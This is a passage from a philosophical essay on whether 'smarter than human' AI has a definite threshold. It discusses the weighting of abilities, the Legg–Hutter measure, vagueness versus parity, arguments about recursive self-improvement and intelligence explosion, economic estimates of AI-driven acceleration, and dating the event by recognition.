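Groups are harder still, because their performance depends on how many people work together, for how long and with what equipment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median person as the standard for AGI and large groups of experts as the standard for superintelligence. They point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task.

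"Smarter than human" doesn't specify which humans. This is mostly ambiguity, and people can remove it by saying which humans they mean, as some published definitions do. But even a comparison with one person at one time leaves open how to weigh that person's strengths against a machine's.

### Weighing strengths against weaknesses

Suppose the human standard is 60 on each of three abilities and a system scores 95, 90 and 30. One way to get an overall score is to give each ability a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Let the weight on the third ability be w, and split the rest equally between the other two. The human's overall score is 60 whatever w is. The system averages 92.5 on the first two abilities, so its overall score is:

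92.5 × (1 − w) + 30 × w = 92.5 − 62.5w

The system's weighted score is higher than the human's 60 only if w, the weight on the third ability, is below 0.52. With equal weights, the system scores about 72, so someone who weights the abilities equally concludes that the system is smarter. Someone who thinks the third ability matters more than the other two together, and gives it a weight of 0.6, gets a score of 55 for the system and concludes that the human is smarter. The two people agree about every test result, so more testing won't settle the matter.

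A system that scores 70, 65 and 61 is less impressive in most ways, but it ranks higher under every weighting because it scores higher on every ability. This is called dominance, which means being at least as good on every ability and better on at least one.

Dominance is sufficient for a clear case, but not necessary. Suppose reasonable people give the third ability a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The first system then scores higher than the human on every reasonable weighting, despite its poor score on the third ability. If the reasonable range runs up to 0.6, the human scores higher on some of these weightings and the system is a borderline case. A system is clearly smarter if it scores higher on every reasonable weighting, and a borderline case if it does so on only some. This is a form of supervaluationism in which each reasonable weighting is one way of making "smarter than human" precise.

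The table shows what happens if developers keep the first two scores at 95 and 90 and gradually improve the third.

| System's score on the third ability | The system wins if the third ability's weight is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.52 |
| 45 | 0.68 |
| 55 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 1 |

If reasonable weights run from 0.2 to 0.6, the system becomes clearly smarter than the human when its third score passes about 38, though it is still far worse than the human at that ability. Each weighting has its own exact crossing point. The range of reasonable weights has no sharp boundary either, since 0.61 is hardly less reasonable than 0.6.

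The arithmetic assumes that a point on one ability is comparable with a point on another, and that the step from 30 to 40 is equal to the step from 60 to 70. If the third test's examiners adopted a marking scheme that left the human's mark at 60 but raised the system's from 30 to 45, the system would then win with any weight below 0.68, even though nobody's performance had changed. Dominance doesn't depend on these assumptions, because a system that does better on every test still does so under any marking scheme that keeps the results in the same order.

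A weighted average also lets a great strength make up for a great weakness. Someone might prefer to judge a mind by its worst ability, in which case the human scores higher, 60 to 30.

Democracy and welfare raise the same difficulties. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask how aspects of such concepts can be combined into an overall comparison when they are measured on different kinds of scale. They draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and discuss what an impossibility theorem in that field implies for these concepts. They propose a qualitative framework for comparing across dimensions. Combining the aspects of intelligence is probably no easier than combining those of democracy.

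### The general factor in human test scores

The best empirical argument for a single scale comes from human test results. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor, now called g, that contributes to performance on all of them.

g is appealing partly because researchers don't have to choose the weights. They calculate them from the correlations between tests, and a test counts for more if its results closely track those of the others. If this worked for machines, it would largely answer the complaint that any weighting is arbitrary.

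Some psychologists doubt that a single scale is enough even for human intelligence. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, describes two alternative theories, both controversial. Robert Sternberg divides human intelligence into practical, creative and analytical kinds, and Howard Gardner has a longer list that includes musical and interpersonal intelligence.

Even if g is real in people, it depends on abilities being correlated, and in machines they often aren't. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly is probably good at other mathematics, while a pocket calculator can do only arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests. Language models already score above the human average on them, but that doesn't show that the models have human-level general intelligence. In their view, the tests at best measure puzzle-solving skills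 that correlate with one kind of ability in humans.

Researchers could look for a general factor in the scores of AI systems instead. They might well find one, since a company with more computing power and better methods could improve many abilities at once. But that factor's weights would come from differences between machines and need not match the weights that come from differences between people. Comparing a person with a machine would still require choosing which set of weights to use.

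### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that doesn't depend on humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they say that a definition of machine intelligence should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

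Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action after any history of actions and observations. The Greek letter ν stands for an environment, such as a maze or a simulated stock market, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually with later rewards counting for less.

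K(ν) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by citing Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Σ adds up the weighted results for every environment that a computer program could produce, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's intelligence.

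This measure gives every agent one number, so "smarter than" becomes as sharp as "taller than". Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, rely on it in their 2026 paper to argue that intelligence is a continuum. They conclude that nobody needs to say exactly where AGI or superintelligence begins, and they don't use the measure to mark a threshold. They also expect real systems to be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

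Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. That isn't a serious objection on its own, since a quantity can be definite even if people can only estimate it. A more serious problem is that K depends on the choice of programming language (technically, the reference machine). A task that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another.

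The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a stock market. On one machine, the maze has a 1-bit program and the market a 3-bit program, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market. Agent B scores 0.5 in the maze and 1 in the market. A's total is 0.475 and B's is 0.375, so A ranks as smarter. On a second machine, the program lengths are swapped. A's total is then about 0.21 and B's about 0.56, so B ranks as smarter.

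The choice of reference machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on others. It also shows that for any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, there is a machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

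One of Leike and Hutter's constructions gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives it zero reward for ever once it departs from that policy. An agent that follows the policy does well there, while a clever agent that explores does very badly. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped to invent it and objectivity was one of the original aims.

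One could fairly object that nobody would choose a reference machine like this, and Leike and Hutter themselves call one of their constructions unnatural. But excluding unnatural machines requires an account of which machines are natural, and they say that none is in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a modest improvement in which the weights are chosen so that an agent that acts completely at random always scores 1/2. This fixes one point on the scale but leaves a lot of freedom elsewhere.

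The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

So the Legg–Hutter measure has the same difficulty as the example with three abilities, on a much larger scale. Choosing a reference machine is a way of choosing weights. One agent is clearly smarter than another if it scores higher under every sensible reference machine. If it scores higher under some and lower under others, the comparison is a borderline case.

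### Is "smarter than human" meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, goes much further. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, he argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Machines already surpass people at arithmetic and at memorizing web pages. Kelly expects future machines to exceed humans in many more dimensions, but doesn't think any one machine will do everything better.

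The squirrel example is a good argument against a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't show that comparing people with squirrels is meaningless. Although squirrels are better at remembering acorns, a person is still smarter on any weighting of abilities that doesn't give extreme weight to that one. Kelly seems to assume that one mind is smarter than another only if it does everything better. By that standard, nobody could call an adult smarter than a baby if the baby were better at even one thing.

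Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the argument, saying that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any human would share. For example, a usually excellent image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't prove the classifier is stupid, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. An outstanding result on one test doesn't prove general intelligence either.

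The main objection to a single scale is that any precise score would be arbitrary. One model of intelligence might score a system at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. If intelligence were like height on a mountain, every route from subhuman to superhuman would pass through the human level, just as every climber who reaches the top must pass the three-quarter mark. On this view, intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, so an AI system could become extraordinary without ever having been at roughly the human level.

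This is a strong argument against an exact crossing point but a weaker one against all comparisons, and they don't consistently use it against all comparisons. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. If agreement among plausible measures can show that one system is narrower than another, it should also be able to show that one is smarter.

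Majumdar's proofs that generality depends on the tasks chosen establish less than one might expect. One theorem shows that the same system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he puts all the weight on either a task the system does well or one it does worse, and sets the pass mark between the system's scores on the two. This shows that some weightings disagree, which the example with w already made obvious, but not that any sensible ones do.

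Majumdar also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose a system may fail 5 per cent of the time and still qualify. If there is one task it can't do, shifting 6 per cent of the weight onto that task is enough to disqualify it. Majumdar describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but his proof works only if they are larger than the permitted failure rate.

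Majumdar shows that if every possible weighting of a list of tasks is allowed, a system's guaranteed score is its score on its worst task. Adding tasks to the list can therefore lower the guarantee but never raise it. Leike and Hutter prove a more extreme result, that no agent dominates any other across the list of all computable environments. The rough reason is that if two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards what the first one did and punishes the second forever.

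Dominance therefore works only with a limited list of abilities, and leaving an ability off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. With a reasonable list, there could be a definite first system that beats the human standard on every item. But if the last item to be met were something like folding laundry, that system might arrive long after everyone had agreed that machines were smarter than humans.

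### Vagueness or parity?

Philosophers disagree about what to say when reasonable weightings conflict. Suppose the system that scores 95, 90 and 30 is a borderline case. It is not exactly as smart as the human. If it were, raising its third score to 31 would make it definitely smarter, but the improved system is just as hard to compare with the human.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome calls two things incommensurate if neither is definitely ahead and they aren't definitely equal. The incommensurateness is soft if it is vague which of them is ahead, and hard if definitely neither is ahead and they definitely aren't equal. Parity, as Ruth Chang describes it, is of the hard kind. She argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, in which case they are "on a par".

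Constantinescu thinks parity is the wrong description of Cee and Dee, because it suggests that they are similar when one is a specialist in mathematics and the other is an all-rounder. This seems to work better as an objection to calling them roughly equal, since parity is supposed to apply to things that are good in very different ways.

Broome argues that there is probably no hard incommensurateness. He used to rely on the collapsing principle. Applied to intelligence, the principle is that if a human is definitely not smarter than a system, but it is unclear whether the system is smarter than the human, then the system is definitely smarter. He now accepts that the general principle has counterexamples, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without the principle.

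Broome puts more weight on the observation that incommensurateness seems to come in degrees. As the third score in the table rises from 0 to 30, more weightings favour the system, and it seems natural to say that the case for calling it smarter than the human gets stronger. Vagueness explains this easily. If all of these systems are definitely not smarter than the human, it is harder to explain what is increasing. Broome says that this evidence is inconclusive, and a defender of parity could reply that the system is simply getting smarter, even though it isn't yet smarter than the human. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out the hard kind, and gives a model that includes both.

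The dispute affects when the crossing happens. Suppose again that reasonable weights run from 0.2 to 0.6 and that developers slowly raise the third score from 0. If Broome is right, it is vague whether the system is smarter than the human until the score reaches about 38, which could take years. If the hard view is right, the system is definitely not smarter during that time, because some reasonable weightings still favour the human. It becomes smarter at around 38, and the date is vague only because the range of reasonable weights has a blurred edge. A believer in parity can therefore date the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence more narrowly than Broome can, but has to accept that machines may overtake people without ever being exactly as smart as them.

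## The view that the threshold lies in the process of improvement

If you pour sand onto a table one grain at a time, no single grain seems to turn it into a heap. But if you pour it the same way onto one pan of a balance, with a brick on the other, some grain will tip the balance, even though the weight of the sand rises just as smoothly.

Some writers think artificial intelligence is like the balance. They accept that ability rises by degrees, but expect that at some level each improvement will produce enough further improvement to keep the process going. For them, the threshold event is the start of self-sustaining improvement. This view seems to free them from deciding which humans to compare a system with, or how to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. It might also explain how system 500 could transform the world when system 499 couldn't.

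Good's argument for an intelligence explosion already contains this idea, but in his version the process starts with a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Later writers asked how much intelligence the process needs.

### The Transcend Point

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code. Its progress depends on its intelligence, its power (its computing hardware) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from that hardware). A more intelligent program can optimize its code better, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. If each gain is much smaller than the one before, the program gets stuck, or "bottlenecks".

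The Transcend Point is where this stops happening. After it, each increase in intelligence leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to sustain the reaction. At a later Singularity Point, the program also increases its power, for example by designing better circuits. If the process then dies out without getting unimaginably far above human intelligence, Yudkowsky calls that point an Inflexion Point instead.

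None of these definitions puts the start of the process at human level. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture and could design new abilities, not just speed up the ones it had. He expected this to happen short of human level, after a delay, and to produce a "snap" that would carry the program rapidly past humans. If he was right, few real systems would be borderline cases of "smarter than human", because the snap would skip most of the middle of the range.

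He took seriously the objection that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, perhaps because evolution ran into a barrier that would stop machines too. He replied that a process directed by genes, much simpler than human intelligence, wires human brains, so the level at which brains stopped improving is little evidence of where a program that rewrites itself would stop. But he allowed that, with just the wrong amount of hardware, a seed AI might stay at human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. He presented the whole essay as a series of educated guesses.

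### The arithmetic

Suppose an AI system gains one unit of ability, and each unit gained enables k more in the next round of improvement. The gains are then 1, k, k², k³ and so on. If k is less than 1, they add up to 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total gain after 100 rounds | Total gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | No limit |
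| 1.001 | 105 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 170 | No limit |
| 1.1 | About 138,000 | No limit |

The last column has a sharp line at k = 1. The total is finite for any constant k below 1, however close to 1 it is, and unlimited for any constant k of 1 or more. Tolerance therefore fails, because a difference in k, however small, can determine whether the gains go on without limit.

The middle column has no such line. After 100 rounds, a system with a k of 0.999 has gained 95 units and one with a k of 1.001 has gained 105. At 1.001, each round's gain is only 0.1 per cent larger than the last, so the gain per round takes about 693 rounds to double. The effects of crossing a sharp boundary in k can therefore appear very gradually.

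How gradual the improvement is depends on how long each round takes. 693 rounds take almost 350 years if each one means training a new model for six months, but less than 12 minutes if a program can rewrite itself once a second.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first, the number of neutrons rose after each pull and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the number would keep climbing, and it did. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down.

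The doubling was so slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products and not from fission itself. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the pile had crossed the threshold for all the neutrons together, but was just short of the more dangerous threshold for prompt neutrons alone.

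Yudkowsky uses the same idea to describe three futures, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which even millions of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would, because the easy discoveries have run out. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. An "intelligence explosion" requires k to be far above 1 when only quick improvements are counted, such as those a system can make by rewriting its software without waiting for new chip factories.

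The combustion case is a problem for anyone looking for a sharp event, because improvement sustains itself without any sudden change. The argument for this case starts from the observation that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests that k for civilization as a whole is already a little above 1.

### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop intervenes, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ will lead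 to AI++ within further decades.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method people use to make AI is easy to extend. Chalmers points out that people already create human-level intelligence by having children, but that getting better at reproducing wouldn't make the children geniuses. Copying a human brain in software might have the same limitation. But people can usually improve programs and learning algorithms soon after getting them to work.

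Chalmers describes the step from AI+ to AI++ as a chain of systems. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ. If each system can build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the chain eventually reaches AI++.

A supporter of the greyscale objection will ask which system was the first AI+. Chalmers replies in a parenthesis that if there is no sharp borderline, the chain can start with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. This is a good reply, because his argument needs a clear case of AI+, and there can be clear cases without a clear first case. In the series of 1,000 systems, the chain could start with system 700. But this makes the date of the first AI+ irrelevant to his argument, so the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know that date.

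The argument relies mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 per cent increase led to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each increase is then half the previous one (k = 0.5), and the total increase would be only about 21 per cent even after infinitely many generations.

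If the thesis holds and the machines also get faster, progress could be extremely quick. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor would need one year to do the same, the next machine six months, and infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop this.

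Chalmers also says that the process could start with a system far less intelligent than a human and still reach AI++, provided that system could make something better than itself. He isn't sure that such systems exist, since humans are the clearest example of something with this ability. But the arithmetic doesn't require k = 1 to fall at human level, so self-sustaining improvement could begin well below that level, well above it or never.

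Chalmers even has a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first, such as some kind of reasoning. This avoids much of the trouble with combining abilities into one score. An explosion in programming ability would then raise other abilities only if they were correlated with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

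### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

A smooth rise could also produce a sharp event if general intelligence is a property that a mind either has or lacks. Thane Ruthenis (2023) takes this view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, writing that there is "nothing in-between".

His main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can in principle perform. A system that falls just short of this can't get there by being made bigger. Ruthenis thinks humans have a similar ability to form and use any new abstraction, such as treating a mass of traders as a market. On his view, the language models of 2023 had an enormous stock of ready-made skills but could gain new ones only through outside training. Once a system can build new ideas out of its own earlier ideas, its thinking can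 improve without outside help.

Ruthenis allows that a system that has just become general might have to grow into its abilities, as our species did when it spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before it built cities. In that case, the mechanism would change suddenly first, and what the system could do would change suddenly somewhat later. He also admits that outsiders would find it very hard to tell a weak general intelligence from an advanced system without generality. Later in the post, he supposes only that generality is binary "or 'approximately' so", which a supporter of the greyscale objection could accept.

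One commenter agreed that this kind of universality is binary, but not that anything dramatic happens when a system acquires it. The commenter expected systems to acquire it when fairly continuous trends, such as how general their skills were, passed some level, and thought language models might already have passed that level. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, so the commenter saw no clear reason why one more feedback loop should be much more powerful than the existing ones.

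Ruthenis answered that existing data may be enough to settle many questions that scientists haven't solved. If so, a mind that could work out the answers by thinking would outpace science that depends on slow experiments. His example was AI systems that predict protein folding better than any method people had designed by hand. That is some evidence for his claim, but protein folding, unlike many scientific problems, was well defined and had plenty of data.

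Another commenter asked why, if humans have general intelligence, a machine that acquired it wouldn't just be like a human. Ruthenis replied that nearly all humans have it, but their brains have limited computing power and can't fully rewrite their own instincts. Both limits come in degrees, so the binary property alone doesn't explain why the machine would quickly surpass humans.

His reply also shows that generality can't be the threshold for smarter-than-human intelligence. If nearly everyone has it, the first machine to have it might be less capable than most people. The analogy with Turing-completeness is imperfect because, strictly speaking, only a machine with unlimited memory can be Turing-complete, and how closely a real brain or computer approaches that ideal is a matter of degree.

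### Easy improvements run out

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea of a runaway. He thought some people imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes himself 1 per cent smarter, and assume the task never gets harder. On that assumption, if the first step takes a year, each later step takes slightly less time than the one before, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 years.

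But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step is 1 per cent harder than the last, the engineer's extra intelligence just offsets the extra difficulty, so every step takes a year and his intelligence grows by a steady 1 per cent a year. If each step is 2 per cent harder, each takes longer than the last. His intelligence still rises without limit, but by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

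Hanson noted that scores on intelligence tests rose steadily during the twentieth century but didn't accelerate. He also noted that computers made chip designers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the designs got harder as well. In his view, being smarter brings a one-time reduction in the cost of some kinds of work, which makes the economy larger but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster afterwards.

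Thorstad develops this objection with more evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more money and labour into it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. He argues that better researchers won't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain.

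Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If researchers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much they speed up that part. Thorstad also argues that better hardware doesn't bring proportionate gains in intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

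Thorstad thinks Chalmers gives very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It also concerns skill at design, which many of Turing's equally intelligent contemporaries lacked. This criticism is convincing, because a thesis about a long series of improvements needs evidence from more than the first one.

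However, Thorstad argues against growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which requires more than a self-sustaining process. He doesn't deny that the proportionality thesis has held at some points in the history of AI. He compares this with world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion. Improvement in AI might likewise accelerate for a time and then slow down.

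Diminishing returns also do not determine whether improvement can sustain itself. In two of the three cases in the engineer example, each step was harder than the last, yet in one of them his intelligence still grew exponentially. Sustained improvement depends on whether researchers, including artificial ones, get better faster than the problems get harder.

### What researchers have measured

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

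Their analysis starts from the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, efficiency improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They ask what percentage faster researchers would find new improvements if efficiency were 1 per cent higher, a response that economists call an elasticity. If the answer is less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls over time. If it is exactly 1 per cent, growth is steadily exponential. If it is more than 1 per cent, the growth rate rises and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

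In the baseline model, the total elasticity has two parts. The first is the direct effect of existing algorithms, which make new ones easier or harder to find. The second is indirect, because existing algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help with research. The strength of this indirect effect is the effect of algorithms on AI capability multiplied by the effect of that capability on research.

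Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, that improving algorithms by 1 per cent makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that making AI 1 per cent more capable speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so growth slows down. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.8 rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. The direct effect would still be far below 1, as it is in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so Thorstad's evidence from those industries doesn't rule out an acceleration in AI.

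Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' capabilities, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be getting stronger.

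The gap between 9 and 15 does not deserve much weight. In a METR (2026) note, two researchers at this AI research organization who co-wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list things that could end an acceleration early, such as shortages of data or computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

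More direct evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1 per cent of speedup took people about 16 hours of work, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the task of speeding up an already highly optimized version. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions.

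This fits Hanson's point, because the agents started after people had found most of the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which AI agents do contribute to research on their own but find only the easy improvements. It compares an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. An early burst of improvements from an agent is weak evidence of how it will do once only the hard ones, the high apples, are left.

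AI companies also report how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual change from people writing all the code, to people copying short snippets from chatbots, to agents that write and edit entire files. It reserves "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors. This standard differs from the economists' because an acceleration could sustain itself while still needing human researchers, as long as it did not need more of them. AI could also build its own successors without human help while progress slowed.

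Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 uses another test, a sustained twofold acceleration. A doubling is easier to look for than an elasticity above 1, but either can occur without the other. A single very useful tool could double the pace of research and then have no further effect. And if the elasticity had only just passed 1, progress might be barely faster than before.

### How sharp is "self-sustaining"?

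If someone specifies a model like the one with k, "self-sustaining" isn't vague. Like "taller than her mother", it has an exact cutoff, which is an advantage over "smarter than human".

But people use the word for several different boundaries. At k = 1 the gains never stop, but each is the same size, so the percentage growth rate falls, which Cunningham and colleagues would call fizzling out. If k stays at 1.1 and the rounds don't get shorter, the long-run result is only steady exponential growth, which they don't count as an acceleration either. According to METR's note, people's use of "recursive self-improvement" varies in a similar way. Some people mean any feedback from AI to better AI, while others require growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

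Whether improvement is self-sustaining also depends on which feedback counts. The nuclear pile was self-sustaining only with the delayed neutrons. Similarly, AI might sustain its own improvement if the profits from it pay for new chip factories, but not if the supply of chips is fixed. If human researchers count as part of the process, it may have been self-sustaining long before computers existed.

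Ambiguities like these are easy to remove, but the choice of scale is harder to settle. Suppose four successive systems score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some test. The gains are 10, 20 and 40, so k is 2. On a scale that goes up by one point each time the score doubles, the gains are 1, 1 and 1, so k is 1. If the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, k is 1 on the first scale and below 1 on the second. Chalmers noticed this problem. He said that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure for which it fails, and he limited it to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. "Well enough" is vague, and the process view was supposed to avoid choosing a scale of intelligence.

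Some quantities, such as computing power and the time it takes to train a model, have a natural scale, so a definition based on them could be quite exact. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might quickly get better at making algorithms more efficient without improving much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. Someone who defines the process more precisely has to do more to show that it leads to anything important.

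How long the process has to last is also vague. Cunningham and colleagues note that their elasticities may change over time, so an acceleration can be self-sustaining at one moment and die out later. Few people would say that a turning point in history had occurred if k rose above 1 for a week and then fell back, but most would if it stayed there for fifty years. No particular number of days makes the difference, so a sorites argument works here as it did for "smarter than human". *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012) defines the singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, and "rapid" has borderline cases too.

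The greyscale objection is therefore weaker against a process definition, but it doesn't disappear. Someone who fixed the scale, the feedback to count and the inputs to hold constant could in principle date the moment when k first passed 1. But that moment would not be the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and it might pass without anyone noticing. If system 499 had a k of 0.999 and system 500 had a k of 1.001, system 500 would eventually achieve vastly more. However, the two would be hard to tell apart for the first hundred rounds, and someone would probably have built system 501 by then.

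## The proposal to date the event by recognition

If the threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing, one remedy is to define the event as people's recognition that something smarter than them exists. Nobody would then need to find the exact level of ability that makes a system smarter than human, because people's recorded reactions would settle the date.

"When people recognise it" is ambiguous, though. It can mean when observers do recognise a smarter intelligence, when suitable observers could recognise one, or the date that people looking back agree on. Suppose a company builds a remarkable system in 2030 and keeps it secret. By 2031, tests exist that would show any competent outsider what it is. The company announces it in 2033, and most experts soon accept the claim. Historians writing in 2060 settle on 2032, because the company began to let the system run its research that year.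 On the three meanings, the event happened in 2033, 2031 and 2032 respectively, although the system was built in 2030.

### Evidence of the event, or part of it

Someone who dates the event by recognition has to decide whether recognition is only evidence that the event has happened or part of what the event consists in. A thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever, because a patient can have a fever without anyone taking their temperature. But people's liking for a song is what makes it a hit. Philosophers call a property like being a hit response-dependent, because having it consists, at least partly, in how people respond.

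If actual recognition is only evidence of the event, it comes at the same time as the event or later, because people can recognise only what already exists. Neptune, for example, existed long before astronomers identified it in 1846. On this view, the event is the arrival of the system, and the greyscale objection still applies to that arrival.

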